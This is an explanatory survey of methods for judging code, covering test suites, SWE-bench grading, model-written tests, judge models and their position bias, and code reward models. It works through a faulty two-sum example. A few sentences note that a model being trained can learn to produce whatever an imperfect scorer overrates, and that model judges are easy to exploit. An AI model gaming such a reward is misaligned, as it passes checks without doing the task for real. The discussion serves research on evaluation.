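# Judging code with tests, execution tools and judge models

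## Judging code and checking the judge

Judging code means deciding whether a program does what someone asked of it, and how well. Programmers do this by running the program on inputs whose right answers they know and by reading the code. In recent years, language models have taken over part of the reading. In *From Code to Courtroom*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) counted 42 studies that use a language model to judge software or related documents, with one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from the first eight months of 2025. They attribute the growth to models now producing code faster than people can review it.

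A test case pairs an input with a check on what the program does with it, usually a comparison with an expected output. A test suite is a collection of test cases. An execution-based label is "correct" if the program passed every case in a suite and "incorrect" if it failed any.

A judge model is a language model used to score or compare pieces of code. It receives the task, the code and an instruction, and it returns a verdict, often with an explanation. In the simplest arrangement, called execution-free judging, the model reads the code but nobody runs it. He and colleagues distinguish three formats by how many programs the judge sees at once. A pointwise judge gives one program a score or a yes or no, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge ranks a larger set. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) uses a listwise judge, which reads several modified versions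 of a coding agent, writes out its reasoning and then orders them from best to worst.

A pointwise judge can reject every program, whereas a pairwise judge has to pick a winner even if both programs are wrong. But pointwise judges often give two programs the same score. In *CodeJudgeBench*, a benchmark for judge models (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), ten models scored correct and incorrect solutions separately on a scale from 1 to 5, and about half of the resulting comparisons were ties.

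### Two programs for one task

Suppose the task is to say whether a list of numbers holds two different elements that add up to a target. "Different" here means standing at different positions, so the list [3, 3] with target 6 should give True. Program A tries every position against every other:

```python
def has_pair(nums, target):
    found = False
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        for j in range(len(nums)):
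            if i != j and nums[i] + nums[j] == target:
                found = True
    return found
```

Program B is much shorter:

```python
def has_pair(nums, target):
    seen = set(nums)
    return any(target - x in seen for x in nums)
```

Program A is correct but slow and clumsy. It tries each pair twice and carries on after it has found an answer. Program B puts the numbers into a set, which Python can search almost instantly, and looks for the partner each number needs to reach the target. It looks better written, but it is wrong. Given the list [3] and target 6, it computes 6 − 3 = 3, finds 3 in the set and returns True, although the list has only one element.

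A weak test suite might have just two cases, both using the list [1, 2, 4]. For target 6 the answer is True, because 2 + 4 = 6, and for target 7 it is False. Both programs pass, so both get the execution-based label "correct". Program B can go wrong only when the target is twice a number in the list, and neither 6 nor 7 is. A third case with target 8 would have exposed the bug, because B would have matched the 4 with itself.

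A reader may or may not do better than this suite. Someone who asks what happens when a number is half the target will find the fault without running anything. But a reader who recognises the set as the usual trick for this problem may accept B, even though the usual version avoids the fault by adding each number to the set only after looking for its partner. If asked only which program is better, that reader would probably pick the wrong one.

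A and B show no meaningful difference in running time on three numbers. On a list of 10,000 numbers with no matching pair, A's inner loop runs 100 million times while B makes 10,000 look-ups, so B is much faster. The timing doesn't show whether B's answers are right.

### What would settle a dispute

The example mixes correctness, efficiency and style, and people who disagree about them need different kinds of evidence.

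A single legal input that breaks a program proves it faulty. Anyone who doubts that B is faulty can run it on [3] and 6. No single run can prove A correct, and neither can a failed search for an input that breaks it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, build their method for checking programs around this asymmetry. Program A is short enough for a person to reason through every case, which is rarely possible with larger software. Some disagreements about correctness are really about what the task requires. Without the remark about positions, two people could disagree over [3, 3], and running the program would not settle it. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, checked disputed programs from coding benchmarks against their written requirements and found eight whose requirements left the input or the expected answer open.

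Measurement settles a dispute about efficiency if the parties first agree on the machine, the inputs and the resource to measure, which may be time or memory. The choice of inputs matters most here, because A and B perform equally well on short lists but very differently on long ones. Timings also vary from run to run, and *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) warns that they are a noisy signal unless the code runs in a tightly controlled environment.

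Running tests or timing the code can't settle a question of style. Two experienced programmers can disagree about whether A's explicit loops are easier to follow than B's single line, and they can only appeal to other people's judgment, either in the project's written conventions or from the maintainer who decides which changes to accept. The answer may differ in another project.

Papers group the criteria for judging code differently. Paul et al. use five criteria: functional correctness, execution efficiency, memory efficiency, readability and maintainability, and security. He et al. use two broad groups, functionality and quality, and put efficiency under quality with readability. That grouping makes efficiency seem more subjective than it is.

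### Evaluating the judge

Judging code means reaching a verdict on a program. To evaluate a judge, researchers give it programs whose status they already know and compare its verdicts with the labels. The two are easy to confuse because both can involve test suites. A team that runs tests on new code is using the tests to judge the code. Jiang and colleagues also run tests on code, but they use the results as labels for evaluating a model. They show the model one program that passed and one that failed, withhold the test results, and ask it which program is correct.

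Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, got their labels by pairing each reference solution with a version that contains a known bug. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, took theirs from developers who had picked one of two model outputs. A judge that scores well on those labels has predicted developers' preferences, which may not match correctness.

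Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels. A judge that accepts or rejects single programs can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is passing code that is wrong, and false rejection is failing code that is right; many papers call them false positives and false negatives. Each rate has its own denominator. Farrag, for instance, counts false rejections as a share of the correct programs and false acceptances as a share of the faulty ones. A judge that accepts both A and B, one of which is correct, has an accuracy of 50%, a false-acceptance rate of 100% and a false-rejection rate of zero. A judge that rejects both has the same accuracy, with the two error rates swapped. Which error does more harm depends on the use. Deng and colleagues note that a false acceptance can stop a repair process before the program is fixed, while a false rejection can discard a correct program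 when a system is choosing among several.

Accuracy on single programs also depends on the mix of correct and faulty programs in the test set. A judge that rejects everything gets a perfect score if every program is faulty. Deng and colleagues therefore built a set with one accepted program for every two rejected ones, but a judge could still reach 67% by always rejecting.

Testing the judge on pairs of programs avoids that difficulty. If each pair has one correct and one incorrect program and the judge must choose the correct one, random guessing scores 50%, so a judge that scores 60% is ten points above chance. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* that agreement with the labels on such pairs is the same as accuracy on a two-way classification.

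The price of using pairs is position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. Imagine a judge that always picks whatever comes first. If the researchers always put the correct program first, this judge scores 100%. If they show every pair twice, once in each order, it is right once and wrong once and falls to exactly 50%. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, write this into their measure. With N pairs,

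accuracy = (correct verdicts in the original order + correct verdicts in the swapped order) / 2N.

The problem affects code judging. Jiang and colleagues, who also average over both orders, found that moving the correct answer from one position to the other changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14%.

Accuracy averaged over both orders can still hide how often a judge's verdict depends on the order. For example, a judge might see 100 pairs of programs, get 60 right in both orders, get 10 wrong in both, and change its choice on the other 30. Its average accuracy is 75%. Mittal and colleagues also report accuracy after discarding the pairs on which the verdict changes, which gives this judge 60 out of 70, or 86%. If every change counts as a failure, the judge scores 60%, and random guessing would score 25% on average. Readers comparing judges across papers need to know which rule each paper used.

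A verdict that changes when the order is swapped doesn't by itself prove a bias towards one position, because a judge that answers at random will change its choice on half of all pairs. Zhao and colleagues therefore also give the judge the identical prompt twice and record how often the two verdicts agree. This noise may be considerable. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), which concerns prose and not code, swapping the order flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and the higher figure is about what random answers would give.

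All of these measures assume that the labels are correct. If the weak suite from the example supplies them, Program B counts as correct, and a careful judge that rejects B is marked as making a false rejection. Farrag found this problem when repeating Jin and Chen's experiment with six newer models. When asked for only a verdict, the models rejected 10.6% of the programs labeled correct, even though the labels had already been audited. Further checks found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit, and the rate fell to 3.7% with adjudicated labels. Farrag looked for defects mainly among programs that the models had rejected, so the lower figure may be slightly too low, but much of the judges' apparent error came from wrong labels.

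### Where people use judge models

Some judges help to rank models on leaderboards. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code completion, has a model score each completion from 0 to 5 for relevance and again for helpfulness, one completion at a time so that order cannot matter. On 450 completions, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with people's, with large disagreements in 11% of cases. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* leaderboard ranks models by their scores against a rubric (a weighted list of criteria), and a language model grades part of it.

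Other judges choose among several answers to the same task. When a model writes ten solutions, at least one is often correct, and the difficulty is finding it. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), small judge models picked a correct solution from ten candidates 52% of the time, compared with 38% for a random pick. The prompt in *JURIST* (2026) includes a warning that hidden tests will go beyond the visible examples, a problem that Program B illustrates. Systems that repair existing software use judges to rank patches (proposed code changes). *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a selector that first drops patches with little support from a pointwise judge, then runs a pairwise tournament among the rest. A patch wins a match only if the judge picks it in both orders of presentation.

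The remaining use is training. Developers use a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, to make another model more likely to write answers that score well. Scoring mistakes are more serious here than on a leaderboard because the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the scorer overrates. For example, a reward based on the weak suite would reward Program B as much as a correct solution.

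### Four positions

Researchers and developers disagree about how to judge code. Some think tests should decide, because anybody can reproduce a failed test. Paul and colleagues argue for models that judge code by reading it, because much real code has no tests or cannot run on its own, and because a program's output does not show qualities such as readability. Findeis and colleagues give the judge a tool so that it can run the code before deciding. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) use tests for whatever a machine can check reliably and a language model to grade the softer qualities.

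## The case for running tests

Anyone who runs Program B on the list [3] with target 6 gets True, but the right answer is False. The program's author, its tidiness or a comment at the top about correct handling of short lists can sway a reader, but none of these changes what the program returns. That is the main argument for letting tests decide. Two people who disagree about the result can each rerun the same case, and neither has to trust the other's reading. Once someone has set up the environment, another run takes only computing time, so one suite can test thousands of programs against the same standard.

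Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, add that developers already rely on tests, since new code usually has to pass them before it enters a project. At the time, most researchers scored generated programs by how closely their text matched a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. But programs with very different text can do the same job. If the reference for the pair-finding task used a set, Program B would share more text with it than Program A would and would probably score higher, although only A is correct. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for programs written by their model Codex and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. They released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with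 an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed the tests for its problem.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

HumanEval's problems ask for a single function, but most programmers spend their time changing existing software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer resolved with a pull request (a patch submitted for review). The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the developer's fix, and must write its own patch without seeing the tests.

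The tests come from the developer's pull request. Jimenez and colleagues ran them before and after applying the developer's fix. Tests that failed before the fix and passed after it are called fail-to-pass tests, and they show whether a patch resolves the issue. Tests that passed both times are called pass-to-pass tests, and they show whether a patch breaks something that used to work. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

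To grade a model's patch, the benchmark's software goes through these steps:

1. Restore the project to its state before the developer's fix.
2. Activate the environment for that version and install the project.
3. Add the developer's tests.
4. Apply the model's patch. If that fails, try to repair the patch's formatting and apply it again.
5. Run the tests and compare the results with the two lists.

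The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. A test that is missing from the output counts as failed, and a patch that still cannot be applied scores zero. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a patch fixing half the bug gets the same result as no patch.

Suppose Program B were part of such a project and a user reported the fault with [3] and 6. The fail-to-pass test would expect False for that input, and the two cases from the weak suite, [1, 2, 4] with targets 6 and 7, would serve as pass-to-pass tests. A patch that makes the function always return False would pass the new test but fail the old one with target 6. A patch that replaces B with A would pass all three and count as resolved, even if the developer had kept the set and fixed the fault another way. A model can therefore solve the problem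 differently from the developer, as long as the tests don't require details missing from the issue. Some tests did require such details, and OpenAI hired 93 developers to filter out tasks with overly specific or unrelated tests, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025).

### What execution needs

Judging code by running it requires an environment where it can run, test inputs, the correct output for each input, and results that don't change between runs.

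Building the environment can take a lot of work, because software often depends on particular versions of other software. Jimenez and colleagues built one by hand for each release of a project, because building one for every task was too laborious and a single environment per project didn't suit the older versions. They still lost about half of the candidate tasks when they tried to install the projects and run the tests. SWE-bench now provides a Docker image for each task, which packages the project with everything it needs to run. The environment also has to contain any damage the code does. Chen and colleagues ran generated programs in a sandbox that blocked access to the host machine and the network, since nobody had vetted the code.

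A test suite can reveal only the faults that its inputs trigger. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) compares two sets of generated tests for one programming-contest problem. The main input sizes reached 100,000 in one set but never exceeded 5 in the other, which is too small to expose a program that breaks the time limit. The model that wrote the small tests had to produce each input together with its expected output, so it used only cases it could work out reliably.

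The right outputs are often harder to get than the inputs. Testers call the source of the right outputs an oracle. In SWE-bench, the oracle is the developer's accepted fix. For a new program, it can be a slow but correct solution. For example, Program A could supply the answers for thousands of random lists, and comparing them with B's answers would soon turn up a difference. Without such a solution, someone has to work out the answers from the task description.

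Tests can give different results on the same code when the program uses random numbers or relies on an outside service, or when the infrastructure running the tests fails. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* has a separate count for likely infrastructure failures, such as a browser that never started, and another for failures that could come from either the environment or the patch. Both kinds still count against the model in the main totals. A repeatable procedure can therefore penalize a model unfairly, although others can use the logs to find out why.

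### When a model writes the tests

Much code has no tests, and supporters of execution increasingly have a language model write them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, use such generated tests to choose among several programs for one task. One model writes N candidate programs and another writes M tests. Each candidate runs on each test, and r(i, j) is 1 if candidate i passes test j and 0 if it fails. The score of a candidate is the number of tests it passes,

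score(i) = r(i, 1) + r(i, 2) + … + r(i, M),

and the candidate with the highest score wins. Not every test has to be right. If the mistakes are scattered, a correct program will fail a few bad tests and still collect more passes than its rivals.

Ma and colleagues trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write these tests, using examples from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. They kept a test only if a known correct solution passed it, and they removed tests that let through wrong solutions written by a weaker model. They then had four models write candidates for HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, and checked the selected candidates with the benchmark's own tests. Compared with a random pick, choosing by CodeRM-8B's tests raised the share of solved problems from 53.6% to 72.0% for Llama 3 8B, from 67.8% to 78.0% for GPT-3.5, from 73.7% to 78.7% for Llama 3 70B and from 83.0%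 to 86.4% for GPT-4o-mini. A general-purpose reward model, which scored the candidates without running them, reached 62.2% with Llama 3 8B's candidates, about ten points less than the generated tests. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the generated tests gained only 1 to 4 points over a random pick.

Most of the benefit of using many tests came from fewer false rejections. A single CodeRM-8B test wrongly rejected 38.6% of correct programs, while 100 tests combined rejected 22.7%. False acceptances rose from 11.2% to 16.5%. In one pairing of models, the share of problems solved fell as the number of candidate programs grew, which Ma and colleagues attribute to wrong programs that happen to pass the tests.

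Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring Verifiers*, built benchmarks to measure how well generated tests pick out the best program. HE-R+ uses the 164 problems of HumanEval+, and MBPP-R+ uses 378 introductory Python problems from a similar collection. GPT-4o wrote correct and deliberately flawed solutions. For each problem, Ficek and colleagues selected about five, spread as evenly as possible from programs that failed nearly all the trusted tests to one that passed them all. The model under evaluation then wrote ten tests, and they checked whether those tests ranked the fully correct program first.

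The experiments covered 17 models: nine standard models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o families, four reasoning models, and four reward models, which scored the programs directly instead of writing tests. The best was o3-mini, whose tests put the correct program first on 88.2% of the HE-R+ problems and 79.9% of the MBPP-R+ problems. DeepSeek-R1 reached 83.8% and 77.5%, GPT-4o 76.8% and 70.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B 55.9% and 48.5%. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote 25 tests instead of ten, its score on HE-R+ rose to 91.6%, but on MBPP-R+ it levelled off at about 80%.

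The best reward models scored about 77% and 75% on the two benchmarks, so on the second they beat the tests of every standard model. They were much worse at identifying the worst program. All 17 models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well write better tests. But the task was easier than it often is in practice. Because the solutions are spread out in quality, the best of the wrong ones usually fails about a quarter of the trusted tests. Program B is wrong only on a narrow class of inputs and would fail far fewer.

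### When tests and code share an error

Voting tends to cancel out scattered mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose a model misreads the problem as allowing an element to pair with itself, and writes Program B accordingly. It then writes three tests from the same misreading: [1, 2, 4] with target 6 should give True, the same list with target 7 should give False, and [3] with target 6 should give True. B passes all three and A passes two, so the wrong program wins. If the last test had expected False, A would have won three to two. The model chose an input that exposes the bug, but because it gave the wrong expected output, the test counted against the correct program.

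The mistake can also come from the code itself, if the model reads a faulty program and assumes its behavior is correct. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) warn of this "circularity of error" in *Consistency Meets Verification*. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a Java program that compared a piece of text with an object of another type, which always gives false. The model treated this result as intended and wrote a test that required it.

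Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect with GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They collected faulty programs that the models had written for three benchmarks and, for each task, kept the one that failed the fewest trusted tests. The models then wrote tests either from the task description alone or with the faulty program in context. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written with the faulty program in context.

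All five models detected fewer faults when shown the code than when given only the task description, by between 9 and 18 percentage points. Adding the description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 points. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't make up the difference, and neither did writing more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many when asked to check its work, but still found fewer faults than it did from the description alone.

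Even in the better condition, the tests missed three quarters of the faults, although they ran more than 95% of the programs' lines. Konstantinou and colleagues chose hard-to-find faults, so the miss rate for ordinary bugs is probably lower. The comparison between the two conditions doesn't depend on that choice, and other studies had similar results. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. Reasoning models wrote more tests that treated the buggy behavior as correct than other models did. Ficek and colleagues also got worse tests when they showed models a solution, even though the prompt warned that it might be wrong. CodeRM-8B may have the same problem, because it reads a candidate program when it writes its tests.

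Hiding the code is therefore a sensible precaution, but it can't remove errors that come from a shared misunderstanding of the task. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes a related problem in which tests written by models are geared to the mistakes models typically make and miss many of the bugs in programs written by people.

Taherkhani and colleagues try to break the circle with a system called ConVerTest, which needs no known correct solution. The model first writes outlines of tests, with inputs but no expected outputs. It completes each outline several times, and the system keeps the most frequent version. Separately, the model writes several programs for the task, questions each one and revises it. The system then runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group gets the score

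score = number of tests passed × √(number of programs in the group).

The system uses a program from the top group in place of the missing correct solution and discards every test that this program fails. Taherkhani and colleagues tried this with three models on two sets of Python problems, BigCodeBench-Hard and LBPP. The table shows the percentage of valid tests, meaning those that the benchmark's real solution passes.

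| Model | Benchmark | Written in one step | After the vote on completions | After the check against programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | BigCodeBench-Hard | 61 | 72 | 86 |
| GPT-5-mini | LBPP | 70 | 77 | 84 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench-Hard | 62 | 76 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Coder | LBPP | 54 | 73 | 88 |
| Gemma (12B) | BigCodeBench-Hard | 35 | 51 | 90 |
| Gemma (12B) | LBPP | 38 | 53 | 84 |

The first column is in line with *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), where tests from a simple prompting method passed only 56% to 59% of the time. ConVerTest's final check kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests, so it did not raise the percentages by discarding nearly everything.

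Agreement can still favor a wrong program. Suppose a model writes ten programs, eight with B's bug and two correct, and all three tests have the right expected outputs. The faulty group passes two tests and scores 2 × √8 ≈ 5.7, while the correct group passes three and scores 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2. The system then picks a faulty program and discards the one test that exposes the bug. ConVerTest works if most of the programs are right or if the wrong ones are wrong in different ways.

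Valid tests can also miss bugs. When Taherkhani and colleagues made small deliberate changes to the correct programs, the final test suites caught between 55% and 85% of the changes. They also examined 100 invalid tests and found that 28 expected something the task didn't require. Another 12 resulted from unclear or incomplete task descriptions, and in those cases a vote can only establish the most common interpretation.

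### Style as a set of checks

None of these tests would distinguish Program A from a tidier program that gives the same answers. One response is to leave style out of the score, as SWE-bench does. A patch that passes the required tests counts as resolved. The other is to turn style preferences into rules that a machine can check. A linter checks for breaches of coding conventions, and a type checker checks for places where the code uses the wrong kind of value, such as text instead of a number. Both use static analysis, which examines code without running it. The case for tests also applies to these tools, because they give the same code the same result every time, whoever wrote it.

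Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, took this approach furthest. They derived 30 instructions from the more than 800 rules of Ruff, a widely used Python linter. The instructions include a maximum line length, a format for documentation and a limit on the number of branches in a function, and each has a checker that returns pass or fail. They added five instructions to every problem in two existing benchmarks and tested 31 models. The highest rate of following all five was 46.8% on one benchmark and 41.0% on the other. A score that combined these checks with ordinary tests matched people's ratings of the models better than either did alone, which is a reason not to leave style out altogether.

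A rule can be checkable without being a good rule. Zhong and colleagues recommend a limit of two to four branches per function. The linter counts three branches in Program A (two loops and a condition), so A fails under a limit of two and passes under a limit of three. Anyone can repeat either result, but somebody has to choose the limit. Program B has no branches by this count and passes under both limits.

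## The case for judging code by reading it

A linter can count the branches in Program A, but it can't measure whether a newcomer would find Program B's single line easier to follow. Someone who reads both can at least form an opinion. Reading also works on code that is hard to run. Suppose a function emails every customer with an overdue invoice. Running it requires a database of invoices and a stand-in for the mail server. A reader can see from the code alone that the function marks each invoice as "reminder sent" before it sends the email, so it will never retry an email that fails.

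Paul and colleagues argue that most code is more like this function than like a contest solution. Code without outside dependencies is very rare, so a model rewarded only for self-contained programs during training learns from an unrepresentative sample. The restriction also rules out most code in Rust, Go and Swift, which compile whole modules at a time. A model could write tests for entire projects, but this is difficult, and the tests may contain the same errors as the code they check.

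Tests can miss faults even when the code runs. They usually supply well-formed inputs, so they may not reveal that a function fails to reject malformed ones as specified. Security flaws often escape for a similar reason. A login function that pastes the username straight into a database query can pass every ordinary test, because ordinary names do no harm, but an attacker can enter part of a query instead of a name. Static analysis catches the familiar forms of this mistake, but Paul and colleagues point out that it looks for predefined surface patterns and misses vulnerabilities that depend on other code or on what happens at run time. A reader can help find those that depend on other code, if that code is available.

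Environments also take a lot of resources to set up. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, give this as their reason for scoring patches without running them, and *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes test execution as an important bottleneck in training coding agents. People could read the code instead, but they are also slow and expensive. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic.

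According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), unit tests cover "only a thin layer of intent", while model judges come closer to what the user wanted but are easier for an improving model to exploit. Paul and colleagues object that rewards based on execution can be exploited, but this objection applies at least as much to the models they propose instead.

### Prompting a general-purpose model

The simplest way to automate the reading is to prompt an existing language model. Tong and Zhang (2024) found in *CodeJudge* that asking for an immediate verdict gave poor results, and they designed two prompting methods to make the model analyze the code first. They call this "slow thinking", after Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

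The first method produces a yes or no in two steps. The model first lists what the task requires, works through the code's logic and reports any requirement that the code doesn't meet. It then receives a second prompt containing only this report and turns it into a verdict. In a good report on Program B, the model would point out that the code never checks whether the partner is a different element, and the second step would then return "no".

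The second method measures how far a program is from being correct. The prompt lists eight kinds of fault at four levels of severity, and the model identifies the ones it finds:

- **Negligible:** an alternative method, a missing import, missing error handling or inefficient code.
- **Small:** a failure to handle edge cases.
- **Major:** a logic error.
- **Fatal:** an undefined function or variable, or incomplete code.

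A formula then combines the severities into a score between 0 and 1. In Tong and Zhang's example, a single major fault gives a score of 0.5. Program A would lose little or nothing for being slow. Program B's fault could count as an unhandled edge case or as a logic error, so its score would depend on which label the model gave it.

Without a reference solution, GPT-3.5 correctly judged 73% of the programs in a multilingual version of HumanEval when it used the two-step method, compared with 65% when asked directly. On a harder benchmark, the two-step method reached only 55%. Tong and Zhang examined 600 of the method's errors, most of them on difficult problems. The model had misunderstood the code in 53% of these errors, misunderstood the task in 26%, and demanded error handling that the task often didn't need in the remaining 21%.

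*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) applies the same idea to whole projects. A model had to decide whether two patches would get the same test results, and it could search the project's files but not run the project or its tests. In one example from Django, a Python web framework, both patches were meant to format the last two digits of a year. The first called a function named `format`, and the second used a different formatting method. With an ordinary prompt, the model assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function and concluded that the patches were equivalent. But the file being patched defines its own `format`, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch crashes.

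Ugare and Chandra's solution was a template that the model must fill in before it answers. The model has to state what each patch changes and trace each test through both patches, with evidence from the code. While filling in the template, the model searched for the definition of `format` and found the problem. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, although the model took almost three times as many steps.

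The same model reached 93% on 200 patches that it compared with the developers' accepted fixes. It could read the tests in both experiments, so the method doesn't need an environment but still relies on existing tests. Some of the errors occurred when an outside library's source code wasn't available and the model guessed what a function did from its name.

### Training a reward model on pairs

Paul and colleagues have several objections to using general-purpose models as judges. When these models have no reference solution, their scores are a poor guide to whether code is correct. Scores written as text are also coarse, which leads to the ties described earlier. Judges that compare two programs at a time can produce inconsistent rankings, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Researchers have trained specialized models to predict the results of running code, but mostly on self-contained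 Python programs, which are the easiest kind to run.

Their alternative, Themis-RM, is a family of six reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, built on the Qwen3 language models. Each model reads a task, a program and a description of the criterion, and returns a single score. Because each program gets its own score, the scores always rank a set of programs consistently.

To train the models, Paul and colleagues needed pairs of programs in which one was better than the other on a known criterion. They found many of them in commits, which are recorded changes to a project. If a developer changes a file to reduce its memory use and the project accepts the change, the new version probably uses less memory than the old one. They collected such pairs as follows:

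1. Search GitHub's public records for commits that changed a single file in an openly licensed project.
2. Find commits that concern one of the five criteria. Search terms such as "memory leak" and "speedup" supplied the examples for training a small classifier for each criterion, which then found more.
3. Keep commits that belong to merged pull requests and that nobody later reversed. The projects had to have at least 15 stars (users' bookmarks), five contributors and ten issues.
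4. Ask several language models to check each change, and discard it if its purpose is unclear or if it has more than one.
5. Ask a language model to write a task description that either version could plausibly answer.

The new version becomes the preferred answer and the old one the rejected answer. This produced 126,586 of the more than 350,000 pairs of code used in training. Others came from programming contests, code-search datasets and correct solutions into which a model had inserted bugs. Before this stage, the models trained on about 110,000 general pairs covering qualities such as helpfulness.

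The criterion is written in the prompt as ordinary text. For readability, the text mentions descriptive names, consistent formatting and modular code. The same two programs can therefore be ranked differently, since program A should score higher than program B if the criterion is correctness but lower if it is speed. About 65% of the training examples named one criterion, 20% listed all five and 15% named none.

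For a criterion p and a task x, let r(p, x, y) be the model's score for program y. If y₁ is the preferred program and y₂ the rejected one, the main part of the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(p, x, y₁) − r(p, x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the first program is better. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred program is two points ahead and 2.13 if it is two points behind. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Two additional terms preserve the model's ability to write the preferred code and keep the scores centered near zero.

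The main term depends only on the difference between scores. A high score therefore means that a program looks better than others, but no particular score separates correct from incorrect code. Someone who wants to accept or reject a single program has to find a threshold separately.

### Results on five criteria

Paul and colleagues also built a benchmark, Themis-CodeRewardBench, with 8,866 pairs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Python has the most pairs (2,566) and C# the fewest (188). To reduce overlap with the training data, they took the benchmark's commits from different projects and a later period.

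| Criterion | Pairs | Pairs from the commit search | Where the other labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 4,778 | 825 | Faulty and repaired contest programs, bugs inserted or marked by people, and model-written programs that fail a few tests |
| Execution efficiency | 1,309 | 238 | Slower and faster programs, mostly contest solutions with measured running times |
| Memory efficiency | 289 | 252 | Memory-saving commits checked by people |
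| Readability and maintainability | 1,499 | 1,371 | Fixes checked with CodeQL, a static analysis tool |
| Security | 991 | 769 | Vulnerable code repaired by language models, known security fixes, and code flagged by CodeQL |

Many of the correctness and speed labels are based on running the programs, but 91% of the readability labels come from the commit search. Those labels show that a developer changed the code, the project accepted the change and language models rated it an improvement, but no panel of programmers compared the two versions.

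A reward model is right about a pair if it gives the preferred program the higher score, so random scores would be right half the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly by each of the six Themis models and some existing ones. Athene, Skywork and Nemotron are general-purpose reward models. AceCodeRM and the model from *CodeScaler* (2026) specialize in code, and R3 writes its reasoning and rating as text.

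| Model | All pairs | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 81 | 88 | 67 | 77 | 75 | 78 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 80 | 87 | 65 | 72 | 75 | 75 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 79 | 87 | 61 | 72 | 73 | 73 |
| Nemotron-70B-Reward | 78 | 89 | 61 | 66 | 66 | 73 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 63 | 74 | 58 | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| R3-14B | 45 | 57 | 42 | 32 | 25 | 30 |
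| Themis-RM-0.6B | 79 | 77 | 80 | 87 | 79 | 88 |
| Themis-RM-1.7B | 83 | 83 | 82 | 87 | 80 | 89 |
| Themis-RM-4B | 88 | 90 | 84 | 92 | 85 | 93 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 90 | 92 | 84 | 92 | 86 | 93 |
| Themis-RM-14B | 91 | 93 | 86 | 94 | 87 | 95 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 92 | 94 | 85 | 95 | 88 | 95 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that existing reward models are mostly unusable for judging anything except correctness. That is fair for AceCodeRM, which did no better than chance on memory, readability and security, but too harsh for Athene, which chose correctly at least three quarters of the time on those criteria. R3's scores below 50% are probably due to ties being counted as errors. On speed, no existing model reached 70%, while even the smallest Themis model reached 80%.

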